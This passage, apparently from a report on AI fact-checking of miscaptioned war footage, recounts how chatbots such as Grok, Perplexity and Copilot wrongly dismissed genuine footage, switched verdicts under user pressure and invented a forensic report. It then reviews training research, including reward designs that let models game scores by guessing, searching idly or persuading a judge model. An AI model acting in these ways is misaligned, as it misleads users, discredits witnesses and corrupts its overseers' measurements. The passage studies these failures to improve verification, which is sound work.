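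*Wired* called these errors expected behaviour, because a model has no information about events after its training data ends. The Tow Center disagreed. It put the same question to ChatGPT on January 5, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. That is plausible, though there was also far more news to find by then. Perplexity told *Wired* that its own system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power on it.

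Whatever the cause, an assistant should always search when asked about recent footage, and if the search fails, it has no grounds for a denial. Perplexity mentioned that its information dated from late 2025, but still told users that they had been misled. Columbia Journalism Review points out that such a confident error can persuade people that they have been manipulated when they haven't.

Even with a search, the first hours are difficult. There may be one report of an explosion and one video, with nothing yet to connect them. An honest answer at that stage could read:

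> I can't tell yet whether this shows today's explosion. As of 2:20 p.m., two news agencies report an explosion in the city (links), but neither uses this video. I searched for three frames with two engines and found only copies from the past hour, but the footage could still be older. It may be possible to match the bridge in the background to a map, and a second video from another angle would help. It's worth asking again this evening.

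The time matters because people may share a screenshot of the answer long after it is out of date. The last sentence matters because a newspaper can update its article, but a chatbot usually doesn't send the user a correction.

If a story seems implausible, an assistant should check the assumption behind that impression before counting it against the footage. After a strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, on Saturday, February 28, 2026, many social media users argued that so many children were unlikely to have been at school on a Saturday. *AI on the frontlines*, from the EBU, an alliance of European public broadcasters, notes that Saturday is a school day in Iran.

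### When the footage shows an atrocity

Grok wrongly attributed genuine pictures from Minab to earlier attacks in Peshawar and Kabul. The Kabul answer contributed to a claim that the Spanish broadcaster RTVE and other outlets had published a fake. RTVE's fact-checkers, quoted by the EBU, said Grok kept repeating its mistake for hours and called the media reports a hoax, while accepting messages from disinformation accounts that offered no evidence.

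Grok also wrongly told users that a video from the Spanish news agency EFE was an old clip from Kabul. The Catalan newspaper Ara (2026) reports that the false verification kept circulating and the correction did not go viral. When a committee representing EFE's staff complained, it received many offensive comments.

A wrong dismissal in such a case discredits the witnesses and journalists, and gives whoever was responsible an excuse. Wrongly endorsing a false picture of an attack can inflame a conflict, and once people find out, it gives them a reason to doubt real ones. During the same war, high-profile accounts shared a video that they said showed the aftermath of a drone attack on the US embassy in Riyadh, but it showed an earlier car accident in the city. Some of the fakes were about Minab itself. The Iranian embassy in Austria published an image of a blood-spattered schoolbag that Google's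 SynthID tool identified as made with Google's own AI.

An assistant should demand the same kind of evidence to confirm footage as to dismiss it. It shouldn't call footage old unless it can link to the old copy, and it shouldn't confirm footage just because the event was real. This standard should hold even when one error seems worse than the other. Many people would say, for example, that wrongly dismissing photographs of dead children is worse than wrongly believing them. But if an assistant leaned towards belief whenever a picture was shocking enough, propagandists would soon learn to supply shocking pictures.

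Grok could not have met that standard for Peshawar. Deutsche Welle compared the videos and found that footage of the 2014 attack looked entirely different. The evidence for Minab was good. Journalists found the school on satellite images, close to two Revolutionary Guard buildings that they identified from signs in Farsi. Eyewitness videos helped confirm the area.

The assistant should also give a separate verdict on each claim. A caption from that week might have read, "Israel bombs a girls' school in Minab, killing 165." By March 4, an assistant could have confirmed that the video showed the school after a strike, but not who fired, since Deutsche Welle was unable to independently verify Iran's accusations against Israel and the United States. The death toll was also uncertain. A UN report put it at around 150, and Iranian state media put it at 165 or more. A single verdict of "not established"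 for the whole caption would have been defensible under the rules, but people who denied that the attack had happened would have quoted it. The answer should therefore begin with what the video shows, then list what is still unknown.

### A user who pushes back

In March 2026, X users asked Grok about a video of a missile hitting a building. Grok replied that it showed a *mascletà*, a loud daytime firecracker display, at that year's Fallas festival in Valencia. It named the city's main square and gave dates in early March. After users challenged this, Grok replied instead that the video showed a building collapsing in Tyre, in southern Lebanon, on March 2 or 3, and that CNN and Euronews had verified the footage.

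Both answers were wrong. Particle.news' *X's Grok Mislabels War Video as Valencia Fireworks Before Backtracking* summarises the work of two Spanish fact-checking teams. The newspaper *La Vanguardia* placed the video in Beirut on November 22, 2024, by matching features of the building with other footage of an Israeli strike that day. EFE Verifica, the EFE agency's fact-checking service, cited a 2024 *Telegraph* article with the same clip and also found the false Valencia story in several languages.

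The users who objected were right that the video didn't show fireworks, but Grok only replaced one unsupported answer with another that sounded better supported. The *Telegraph* article had been online for more than a year, so a proper search might have found it when Grok gave either answer.

In the Minab case, Grok did the opposite and refused to change its verdict for hours. Either response is a mistake if it depends on how hard the user pushes. If the user offers something new, such as a link, a longer copy or a street name, the assistant should check it and say whether it changes the verdict. Otherwise, the assistant should repeat the verdict once, with the deciding evidence, and ask why the user disagrees.

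Asking is worthwhile because an objection is some evidence, though weak, and the user may live on that street. In the Glasgow example, if users object 60% of the time when the assistant has wrongly rejected a caption and 40% of the time when it has rightly rejected one, a single objection raises the probability that the caption is true from 4% to about 6%. If the same user objects ten times and the model treats each objection as fresh evidence, the probability climbs to 72%, even though the user has only repeated the objection.

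A challenge is also a good time for the assistant to recheck the evidence for its first answer. It should keep an answer that rested on an identical copy from a reliable publisher. But if the answer rested on what the scene looked like, as Grok's fireworks answer probably did, the assistant should withdraw it and search again, even if the user has offered no evidence. It should also tell the user that the new answer comes from a new search, so the user doesn't think it changed its answer to be polite.

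### Whether an assistant should give verdicts at all

Some people who study these failures would prefer chatbots to gather the evidence and leave the verdict to the user. Alex Mahadevan told Factnameh that nobody should trust Grok on its own to verify a photo or video, and he advises users to ask it only about what is visible.

There is a principled argument for this as well as a practical one. Anthropic wants its model to protect people's ability to reason for themselves, because it talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society as a whole. Scale also changes what an error rate means. If a thousand people ask about the same clip and the assistant relies on the same evidence each time, a 4% chance of being wrong means a 4% chance that nearly all of them get the wrong answer, rather than the likelihood that about 40 of them do.

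But evidence without a verdict is less neutral than it seems, because the assistant still chooses what to include and what to put first. The weak answer about Tel Aviv shows how a list of true facts can push a reader towards a false conclusion. Leaving out the verdict is also unhelpful when the matter is simple. If the clip was online in 2020, it can't show a strike in 2026. Making users work that out for themselves does little for their independence, and some will miss it. Mahadevan's warning is strongest when a model judges from the picture alone, and weaker when the verdict rests on a page that the user can open.

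Full Fact argues for referral, saying that chatbots may be a useful starting point but can't replace fact-checkers or human judgment. It advises people to find credible primary sources and compare them. As a fact-checking charity, Full Fact has an interest in that conclusion, but its trial supports the conclusion. Fact-checkers can also phone a witness or a fire service, which most assistants can't, and they publish under their own names and correct their mistakes in public.

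Most of the errors in the trial came before Full Fact had published anything on the claim. Telling a user to consult a fact-checker at that point doesn't help them, and they will probably believe the caption or ask a less careful chatbot.

On balance, an assistant should give a verdict when it can link to decisive evidence, as it could have done for Glasgow. When the evidence is thin or conflicting, it should set out what it found and leave the verdict open. Referral then works best if it specifies who could answer which question, rather than just telling the user to ask an expert. For example, an assistant can tell the user that EFE published the video and could say who filmed it, or that a fluent Arabic speaker could settle one disputed phrase.

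## Training a model to investigate

Giving a model tools doesn't teach it to use them. In *MM-VeriAgent*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave nine checking tools to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model. They asked it whether posts were real and, if not, whether the problem lay in the text, the image or the match between them. Its accuracy on this four-way question fell from 34.3% without tools to 26.0% with them. After training with the same tools, it scored 70.4%.

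### Learning from examples and from practice

Supervised fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text and trains it further on a smaller set of worked examples. For this task, each example is a trajectory, the full record of one investigation, with its reasoning, tool calls, results and final answer. Training makes the model more likely to write what the example contains at each step. The model learns what a good investigation looks like, but it may not learn to recover from mistakes that the examples never include.

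In reinforcement learning, the model carries out investigations itself, and a scoring rule called the reward gives each one a number. Training then makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Many recent systems use a method called GRPO, in which the model tries the same case several times and the software compares the attempts:

advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

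Suppose a model investigates one caption four times and reaches the right verdict once, earning 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the successful attempt an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training then makes every step of the successful attempt more likely, including any pointless search or lucky guess. If all four attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the case.

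Developers usually fine-tune a model on example cases before training it with reinforcement learning. When *FactGuard* skipped fine-tuning, its model mostly stopped using its tools during reinforcement learning. Once a model has been fine-tuned, reinforcement learning can help more than additional examples. Li, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 8,000 cases, and it reached 59.6%. Fine-tuning on 2,000 more cases raised this only to 59.8%, while using the same 2,000 for reinforcement learning raised it to 70.4%.

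### What the training data needs

A training set for miscaptioned media should contain authentic photos and clips, each with at least one true caption and one false one, so that the model can't learn the answer from the photo or clip alone. The true and false captions should also come from similar sources. In the COVE test, for example, GPT-4 wrote the true captions but not the false ones, so a model trained on those pairs could learn to recognise GPT-4's style.

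The set also needs saved search results. A live search for an old claim often finds the fact check that settled it, so the model would practise copying verdicts. Saved pages can preserve what was online when people first asked about the claim.

Saving tool results also makes training faster. Li, Xia and colleagues had GPT-5-mini investigate every training case five times and stored what each tool returned. Using the stored results during reinforcement learning cut the time per case from 40.3 seconds to 6.5. This worked because their tools always ran on the post itself, so the same call always returned the same result. A model that writes its own search queries will often write one that has no saved results. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *From Verdict to Process* by using a fixed collection of web documents that their model could search with any query. For miscaptioned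 media, the collection would also need searchable images linked to dated pages, including reposts and lookalikes that the model has to reject.

Trajectories need review because a model can reach the right verdict through a bad investigation. They usually come from a larger "teacher" model, and some developers give the teacher the correct answer in advance, as *FactGuard* did. *Sparse Evidence Can Suffice* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did the same and told the teacher to gather evidence for the known label. This produces many examples that end in the right verdict, but a teacher told that a caption is false will look for proof that it is false, whereas an assistant has to investigate without being given the answer. Some examples should therefore show the teacher following a plausible lead and giving it up.

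Cases that nobody can settle are the easiest to leave out of training data. The data reviewers for *EviScene* rejected unclear or unresolved images, but Yang and colleagues used text claims whose labels include "Not Enough Evidence" and "Conflicting Evidence". Developers could make similar cases for footage by removing the decisive page from the saved results of a solved case. If the remaining pages don't settle the question, the correct verdict becomes "not established", and the model can compare the two versions.

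### How EviScene learned from a larger model

*EviScene*, from October 2026, describes one of the most detailed attempts to train a model to investigate images. Its agent receives a picture and has to decide whether the situation it shows is factually supported. It can take up to 24 actions, using three groups of tools:

- **Visual tools** describe the scene, read text, count objects and examine selected areas.
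- **Retrieval tools** search the web for text or images and run reverse image searches.
- **Evidence tools** open web pages and compare the picture with reference images.

Individual tools also have limits, such as two reverse image searches and 16 text searches, and the agent cannot access fact-checking sites. Before each action, it notes what it learned from the last result, one open question, and what the next action should clarify.

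The teacher was Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, and the student was the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The teacher had up to three attempts at each training image, and the developers kept the first trajectory that passed review. The 8,647 images yielded 4,872 trajectories, so about 44% of the images produced no usable example. Those images were probably harder than average, so the student learned mostly from cases the teacher could handle.

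The reviewer must check whether the teacher tested the fact that decides the case and whether its observations support its conclusion. A search that found nothing isn't enough on its own to justify a verdict of "fake". The reviewer must also note whether the teacher repeated failed actions, since the student would learn that habit too.

During fine-tuning, the developers gave different parts of each trajectory different weights:

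loss = −Σ weight × log(probability the model gave to the correct next piece of text)

| Part of the trajectory | Weight |
|---|---|
| Tool calls and the final report | 2 |
| Reasoning | 1 |
| Instructions and tool results | 0 |

Training lowers the loss. If the model gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 50%, that adds about 0.69 to the loss in the reasoning and 1.39 in a tool call, so training corrects tool calls more strongly. Tool results add zero, so the model reads them but doesn't practise writing them. This is the most important choice for an honest investigator, because otherwise the model would learn to invent plausible search results, much as Copilot invented a forensic report.

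### Going back to the earliest mistake

The second stage of training uses the student's own investigations:

1. The developers freeze a copy of the current model and have it investigate new cases.
2. Another model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, looks for the earliest mistake from which the investigation could have recovered.
3. Gemini writes a short hint about how to approach that decision. The hint can't contain the answer, an exact search query or an exact tool call.
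4. The frozen copy reads the hint and continues from that point to a final report.
5. Gemini accepts the new step only if it corrects the mistake and leads to a correct report that the evidence supports.
6. The student trains on the corrected step without seeing the hint, and the developers repeat the process with the updated model.

Suppose the model sees a Spanish shop sign in a flood photo, assumes the photo is from Valencia and runs ten searches for floods there. Its final verdict is wrong because it treated the sign as proof of the city. A useful hint might be, "Consider where else this sign could appear." If the model then searches more widely and finds the right flood, it trains on that one decision, not on the ten searches that followed the error.

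This is more precise than a reward for the verdict, which penalizes every step of a failed investigation equally. The student also trains on good decisions from successful investigations, so that it keeps making them. However, the method depends on Gemini finding the right step. An investigation may contain several mistakes, and if it succeeds after a hint, that doesn't prove that the chosen step caused the failure.

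### What the training changed

The developers tested the agent on EviLens, their collection of 10,174 images. The test set has 377 images that the evidence supports and 1,150 that it refutes. Recall is the share of each group that the model classifies correctly, and balanced accuracy is the average of the two recalls.

They also report a "strict evidence sufficiency rate", which counts an image only if the verdict is correct and the answer itself gives enough evidence for the fact that decides the case. The model can use a different source or route from the reference answer. This measure suits fact-checking because it gives no credit for a correct guess without evidence.

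| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | Balanced accuracy | Recall, supported images | Recall, refuted images | Correct with sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools, no extra training | 65.70% | 79.05% | 52.35% | 1.70% |
| Tools, no extra training | 72.34% | 51.19% | 93.48% | 42.89% |
| Tools and fine-tuning | 78.81% | 76.39% | 81.22% | 50.49% |
| Tools and both stages | 79.05% | 80.11% | 78.00% | 52.26% |

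With tools but no extra training, the model rejected almost half of the supported images. Training largely removed this bias, but the model then missed more of the refuted images. Because three-quarters of the test images are refuted, its overall accuracy fell from about 83% to 78.5%. A model that always answered "refuted" would have scored 75.3%.

Balanced accuracy is the better measure for an assistant because it equals the expected accuracy when half the cases are true, which seems to be roughly the share among those people question on X. By this measure, the training helped considerably, mainly by making the model less likely to reject something true.

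Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. The second stage added only 0.24 points of balanced accuracy and 1.77 points of evidence sufficiency, or about 27 images. Gemini 3.7 Flash also graded the test answers, so the student may have partly learned what Gemini rates as good evidence. Even after both stages, about a third of the correct verdicts lacked sufficient evidence.

To see which tools mattered, the developers removed one group at a time from the fully trained agent:

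| Tools removed | Balanced accuracy | Correct with sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.05% | 52.26% |
| Web search | 74.37% | 35.89% |
| Both kinds of image search | 74.52% | 40.01% |
| Page reading and image comparison | 76.55% | 46.04% |

Removing tools reduced evidence sufficiency more than accuracy every time, so the model often still guessed correctly but could no longer support its answer with enough evidence. The experiment removed reverse image search and image search by text together, so it can't show how much reverse image search alone contributed, which would be useful to know for miscaptioned media.

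The results may not transfer to miscaptioned footage. The agent receives no caption, so it never has to work out what a post claims or connect that claim to the picture. In addition, AI models generated 8,246 of the 10,174 images for the collection. The main task with an old photo is to find the original, which doesn't exist for a generated picture of an event that never happened.

Some of the test is closer to the problem of real media in a false context. EviLens includes images whose visible text or presentation gives the wrong date, place or event, and Dufour and colleagues found that false claims often appear on the image itself. On the 289 test images from the web, which include circulating photographs, training raised balanced accuracy from 73.34% to 77.21% and the number of correct answers with sufficient evidence from 111 to 145. These gains are encouraging, but researchers still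 need to test the agent before and after training on authentic media with true and false captions.

### FactGuard's reward

*FactGuard*, from February 2026, applies reinforcement learning to videos. Its model is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and it has two tools. One searches the web and returns titles and short extracts. The other takes four frames from a part of the video that the model chooses. There is no reverse image search, and the model doesn't read full web pages. After fine-tuning, it makes eight attempts at each video and earns this reward for each:

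R = R<sub>accuracy</sub> + R<sub>format</sub> + λR<sub>risk</sub> + R<sub>tool</sub>

| Term | Effect |
|---|---|
| R<sub>accuracy</sub> | Rewards a correct verdict |
| R<sub>format</sub> | Rewards putting the reasoning and verdict in the required format |
| R<sub>risk</sub> | Subtracts α for calling a real video fake, or γ for calling a fake one real |
| R<sub>tool</sub> | Adds a bonus if the model used a tool and was right, subtracts a penalty if it used one and was wrong, and is zero if it used none |

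λ sets how much the risk term counts. Developers can use α and γ to choose which error training discourages more. When they made the penalty for calling a real video fake twice the penalty for calling a fake video real, 83.2% of the model's "fake" verdicts on one test were right, up from 82.2% with equal penalties. But it caught only 75.0% of the fakes, down from 80.6%. Developers should probably start with equal penalties if they want an assistant to require the same standard of evidence for accepting and rejecting a caption.

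The trained model did better than its untrained version and Fact-R1, an earlier system that also used reinforcement learning:

| Test | Untrained model | Fact-R1 | FactGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeSV, Chinese short videos | 55.6% | 75.6% | 79.3% |
| FakeTT, English TikTok videos | 54.9% | 74.4% | 75.3% |
| FakeVV, videos with true or altered titles | 52.9% | 81.2% | 83.0% |

FakeVV most closely resembles miscaptioned media. According to Zhao and colleagues, its false examples pair a video with a title that has an altered name or other detail. But these alterations are more uniform than the false captions people write, and Fact-R1 and FactGuard had both been trained on other examples from FakeVV.

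Scores from different papers are hard to compare. On FakeSV, the older text model BERT scores 65.4% in *FactGuard* but 78.4% in Zhao and colleagues' table, so the task or the setup must have differed between the two papers.

### What the tool reward teaches

Paying for a tool only when the verdict is right sounds sensible, since it discourages pointless searches. But it can also teach the model to search in the wrong cases. Suppose the bonus and the penalty are both 0.2, and the model is right with probability p whether or not it searches. On average, using the tool then adds:

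0.2p − 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2(2p − 1)

On an easy case, where the model's chance p of reaching the right verdict is 0.9, a useless search adds 0.16 to the expected reward. On a hard case with p = 0.4, it lowers the expected reward by 0.04. The tool term therefore encourages searching when the model already knows the answer and discourages searching when the model is usually wrong, as is likely with new footage from a breaking event. If a search makes the right verdict more likely, the rewards for accuracy may outweigh the loss, but the tool term still discourages searching whenever the model is more often wrong than right.

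The tool term improved the results slightly. Without it, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.7% on FakeSV and from 75.3% to 74.7% on FakeTT, a difference of roughly nine videos on the first and two on the second. These differences don't show whether the searches found anything relevant.

One of the paper's examples shows why that matters. The video's title says a Toronto bar cheered when the basketball player Kevin Durant was injured. The model searched to find out whether Toronto Raptors fans had cheered the injury and found reports that they had. It then looked at four frames, decided the crowd appeared to be cheering and answered "real". The reports were about fans in general, not this bar or this clip. In training, this investigation would still have earned the full tool bonus, even though it repeated the mistake Grok made with the strikes on Tel Aviv.

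The model also can't abstain. Its instructions require one label, "FAKE" or "REAL", and the reward covers only those two. The agent in *EviScene* has to choose between two verdicts as well, although its instructions say that incomplete evidence proves neither. An assistant that learns from either system would need new training cases and a reward for answering "not established".

Some rewards make guessing a better choice than declining to answer. *RAAR* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a system for text misinformation, gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, so a model with no idea should always guess. Test scores can have a similar effect. Luo and colleagues counted every "cannot determine" as an error when they compared their video system with general models. Developers who choose a model by such a score will tend to pick one that never gives that answer.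 Rewards based on a model's stated confidence can address part of this problem.

### Rewarding evidence as well as verdicts

Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward. Their model breaks a written claim into questions, searches for answers and gives a verdict. They trained one version with a reward only for the verdict, and another with additional rewards when its questions and answers resembled those written by human annotators. The stricter score in the table counts a correct verdict only if its evidence is close enough to the annotators'.

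| Model | Accuracy, verdict reward only | Accuracy, evidence rewards added | Stricter score, verdict reward only | Stricter score, evidence rewards added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.6% | 68.8% | 34.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.8% | 70.2% | 31.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 69.6% | 39.0% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.2% | 70.3% | 35.4% | 46.4% |

The stricter score was bound to improve somewhat, because it measures something close to what the extra rewards encouraged. All four models also became more accurate, which is better evidence that the rewards helped. The claims were text, so the result doesn't show how much such rewards would help with footage.

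Li, Xia and colleagues found a similar effect with posts that combine text and images. They compared the evidence the model cited with a reference list:

evidence reward = items on both lists ÷ all different items on either list

If the reference list has four items and the model cites three, two of them correct, it earns 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4, because the two lists contain five distinct items. Citing everything doesn't help, because each irrelevant item increases the divisor. The model receives this reward only if it also identifies the right kind of problem. Without the evidence reward, accuracy fell from 70.4% to 66.1% on the four-way question and from 83.2% to 77.1% on whether the post was real.

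However, with a fixed list, a model that proves a photo is old using an unlisted page earns a smaller reward than one that finds the expected page. The evidence measure in *EviScene* avoids this by accepting any sufficient evidence, but another model then has to decide what is sufficient.

True captions need special care because no single finding confirms most of them. A model that learns to stop at the first contradiction may end its search too early when there is no contradiction to find. Zhao and colleagues penalize their agent for unnecessary steps and give it a bonus for examining varied evidence if its verdict is correct. They designed the bonus partly for real videos. Their system looks for evidence inside the video and doesn't search the web, so for miscaptioned media the bonus would have to cover outside sources too.

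Rewards can also go to individual steps. *EG-GRPO* (2026) uses a language model to decide which searches obtained evidence, then gives those searches credit. In a check of 67 pieces of evidence from ten investigations, that model agreed with people 91% of the time on whether the sources supported the evidence. This result is promising, but the sample is small, and the model's wrong judgments would misdirect training.

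Developers could also check that the reasoning leads to the verdict. *IVT-Guard* (2026), a system for detecting AI-generated media, shows a second model the reasoning without the final answer and asks which answer it supports. The extra reward is positive only if the second model's answer, the original answer and the correct label all agree. This would discourage answers that contradict their reasoning. But invented evidence can also support a verdict, so developers would still need to compare the reasoning with the actual tool results.

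### The shortcuts each reward invites

In shortcut learning, a model scores well by using patterns that happen to predict the label in a dataset but have little to do with the task. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) notes that many text systems report over 99% accuracy on public collections of fake news, although judging a claim generally takes evidence from outside the text. A score that high is a reason to check what the model has learned.

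The simplest way for a model to earn reward without investigating is to always guess the more common answer. *Towards Explainable Bilingual Multimodal Misinformation Detection and Localization* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of 104,000 news images with subtitles, about 80% of which contain something false. A model that always answered "false" would be right about 80% of the time. If the reward depended only on verdicts, a model that investigated every case and was right 75% of the time would earn less. But if half the captions people ask about are true, the model that always says "false" would be wrong half the time. Training on equal numbers of true and false captions removes this incentive.

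A training set with equal numbers of true and false captions can still be unbalanced within each event. *Nip Rumors in the Bud* (2026) found that in FakeSV, FakeTT and a third video collection, most news events have only real videos or only fake ones. A model trained on such data can learn that anything about a certain earthquake is fake, and then misjudge a real video of it. Each event should therefore have both true and false captions, and no event should appear in both the training and test sets.

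The wording of a post can reveal the label too. Zhao and colleagues tested the part of their system that judges evidence on the post's description alone, without the video. It was right 77.12% of the time on FakeSV and 66.22% on FakeTT, compared with 92.62% and 91.64% for the full system. Some descriptions may contain legitimate clues, but a model that relies on tone will misjudge excited eyewitnesses and calm liars. The version trained on FakeTT was only 73.2% accurate on FakeVV, although the different task may explain part of the drop.

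A model can also learn to use signs of AI generation as a shortcut. EviLens includes generated pictures of real situations, which helps prevent this. But in its training images, the evidence refutes 74% of the pictures generated for the collection and only 45% of those from the web. A model could therefore improve its score by treating an artificial look as a sign of falsehood, which its instructions forbid. The same habit would make it more likely to accept a false caption on authentic footage.

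Different rewards for evidence allow different shortcuts. If every search is rewarded, as every valid text query is in REVERSE, the model can search without a purpose. If the reward measures similarity to a reference answer, the model can imitate the wording of a good answer. If another model judges the evidence, the model being trained can learn to write whatever persuades the judge. Evidence rewards are still useful, because a reward for the verdict alone gives a lucky guess as much credit as a careful investigation.

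For miscaptioned media, some checks could be automated. A program can use the saved record to confirm that the model opened the page it cites, that the page contains the same image, and that its date matches the one the model reported. These checks make it harder for the model to succeed through persuasive writing alone. A person or another model would still have to judge whether the page proves what the answer says it does. Reviewers should look closely at correct verdicts as well as wrong ones, because the model may have reached a correct verdict by a shortcut.

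## Training confidence that matches accuracy

Suppose a model is checking a video of a riot. It has found no earlier copy and can't match the street to a location, and the little evidence it has makes the caption 55% likely to be false. If training gives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for anything else, answering "false" averages 0.55 and answering "not established" always gets 0, so the model does best by guessing, however weak the evidence is.

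Developers can bring an assistant's confidence closer to its accuracy by penalising wrong verdicts or by rewarding accurate statements of confidence. The main experiments on these methods, from 2025 and 2026, used text questions, logic and maths problems, and general questions about images. None used miscaptioned media, so they can help developers choose which rewards to try, but they don't show how well the resulting assistant would judge captions.

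### Why models guess

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) traces confident errors to two causes. The first is the initial stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word. Grammar follows recurring patterns, but a person's birthday, like the date or photographer of a news photo, follows no pattern and may appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

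The second cause is the scoring in later training and testing. Most popular tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores higher if it guesses when uncertain. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini but got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that even when a model has a search tool, this scoring still rewards guessing whenever the search fails to settle the question.

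### Making wrong verdicts costly

Suppose a right verdict earns 1, no verdict earns 0 and a wrong one loses k. If the model's verdict has probability p of being right, answering earns on average:

p − k(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is above k/(1 + k). A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75% and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. With k = 3, a verdict that is 55% likely to be right earns an average of 0.55 − 1.35 = −0.80, so the model should abstain. A verdict that is 80% likely to be right earns an average of 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20.

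Developers can also reward abstaining, as in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026). If a correct verdict scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.75, the confidence threshold for giving a verdict is again 75%.

A penalty of 1 is too low if the model only has to decide whether a caption is true or false. The more likely answer always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so abstaining never has a higher expected score than answering. The penalty has to be above 1, but even a high penalty doesn't replace the minimum evidence for each verdict. A model could be 90% sure, based on the account that posted a caption, that the caption is false and still have no evidence to show the user.

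Simply telling a model about the penalty has had limited success. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 leading models maths, medical and science questions and warned them that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, answering gives a better expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above 99%. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, although more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

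Kalai and colleagues found that four newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, abstained more on SimpleQA as the stated stakes rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. The other group of models hardly responded to the stakes, perhaps because the questions and models were different, but both groups were overconfident.

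Training with the penalty works better. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on hard maths problems with different values of k:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 89% | 11.4% | Almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half of the errors and reduced right answers by about one percentage point. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 reduced errors by another 3.5 points but right answers by about 25 points. That increase is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does about seven times as much harm as a right one does good. For captions, developers would have to estimate this ratio before choosing k, and the estimate should cover wrongly rejected captions as well as wrongly accepted ones.

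### Rewarding honest confidence

Penalties teach a model when to stay silent, but they don't show how sure it is when it answers. The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging forecasts, can teach this. The model states a confidence q along with its verdict. It then loses (1 − q)² if the verdict is right and q² if it is wrong. If the true probability of being right is p, the average loss is:

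p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model can't affect the last term by changing what it says about its confidence. The term (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so the model loses least by stating the true probability. If a verdict has a 70% chance of being right, for example:

| Stated confidence | Loss if right | Loss if wrong | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
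| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The squaring is essential. Without it, the loss would be the distance between the stated confidence and the outcome, and a model that is right 70% of the time would have an average loss of 0.42 if it said 70% but only 0.30 if it claimed to be certain.

If developers train a model with the Brier score alone, it can avoid any penalty by naming a place that has no chance of being where a photo comes from and stating zero confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) fix this by adding 1 to the reward for a correct answer. A model whose stated confidence matches its chance p of being right then earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. That is 0.49 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, 0.81 for one with a 90% chance and 0 for one with no chance, so training still favors the answer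 most likely to be right.

According to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), the reward for correctness must outweigh the one for calibration. If a correct answer earned only 0.5, an honest answer with a 40% chance of being right would average 0.20 − 0.24 = −0.04, and the model would do better by being deliberately wrong. Damani and colleagues show that the logarithmic score, a common alternative to the Brier score, has this problem because its penalties have no upper limit.

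To test their reward, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. Answering a question with a missing paragraph resembles checking a caption when the search doesn't return the decisive page.

The researchers measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar stated confidence, then averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. For example, if a model states 90% confidence in a group of answers and gets 60% of them right, the gap for that group is 0.30.

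| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other sets of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Brier reward added | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Adding the Brier reward almost eliminated calibration error on familiar questions, with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, training for correctness alone left calibration worse than no training at all. Adding the Brier reward halved that error to 0.21, which is still large. An assistant trained on footage of floods and protests could therefore be well calibrated on those subjects but poorly calibrated on a new kind of footage.

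Stated confidence is more flexible than a fixed penalty for wrong answers because a developer can change the threshold for answering without retraining the model. However, when Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two approaches on maths, models trained with a penalty did better whenever errors were penalised. The researchers also trained a single model to adjust to the penalty stated in the prompt, but its abstention rate varied by only eight percentage points across penalties, compared with 34 for models trained separately for each one. A penalty might therefore work better for a news app with fixed standards, while calibrated confidence might work better for a general assistant.

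### Separating what the model saw from what it inferred

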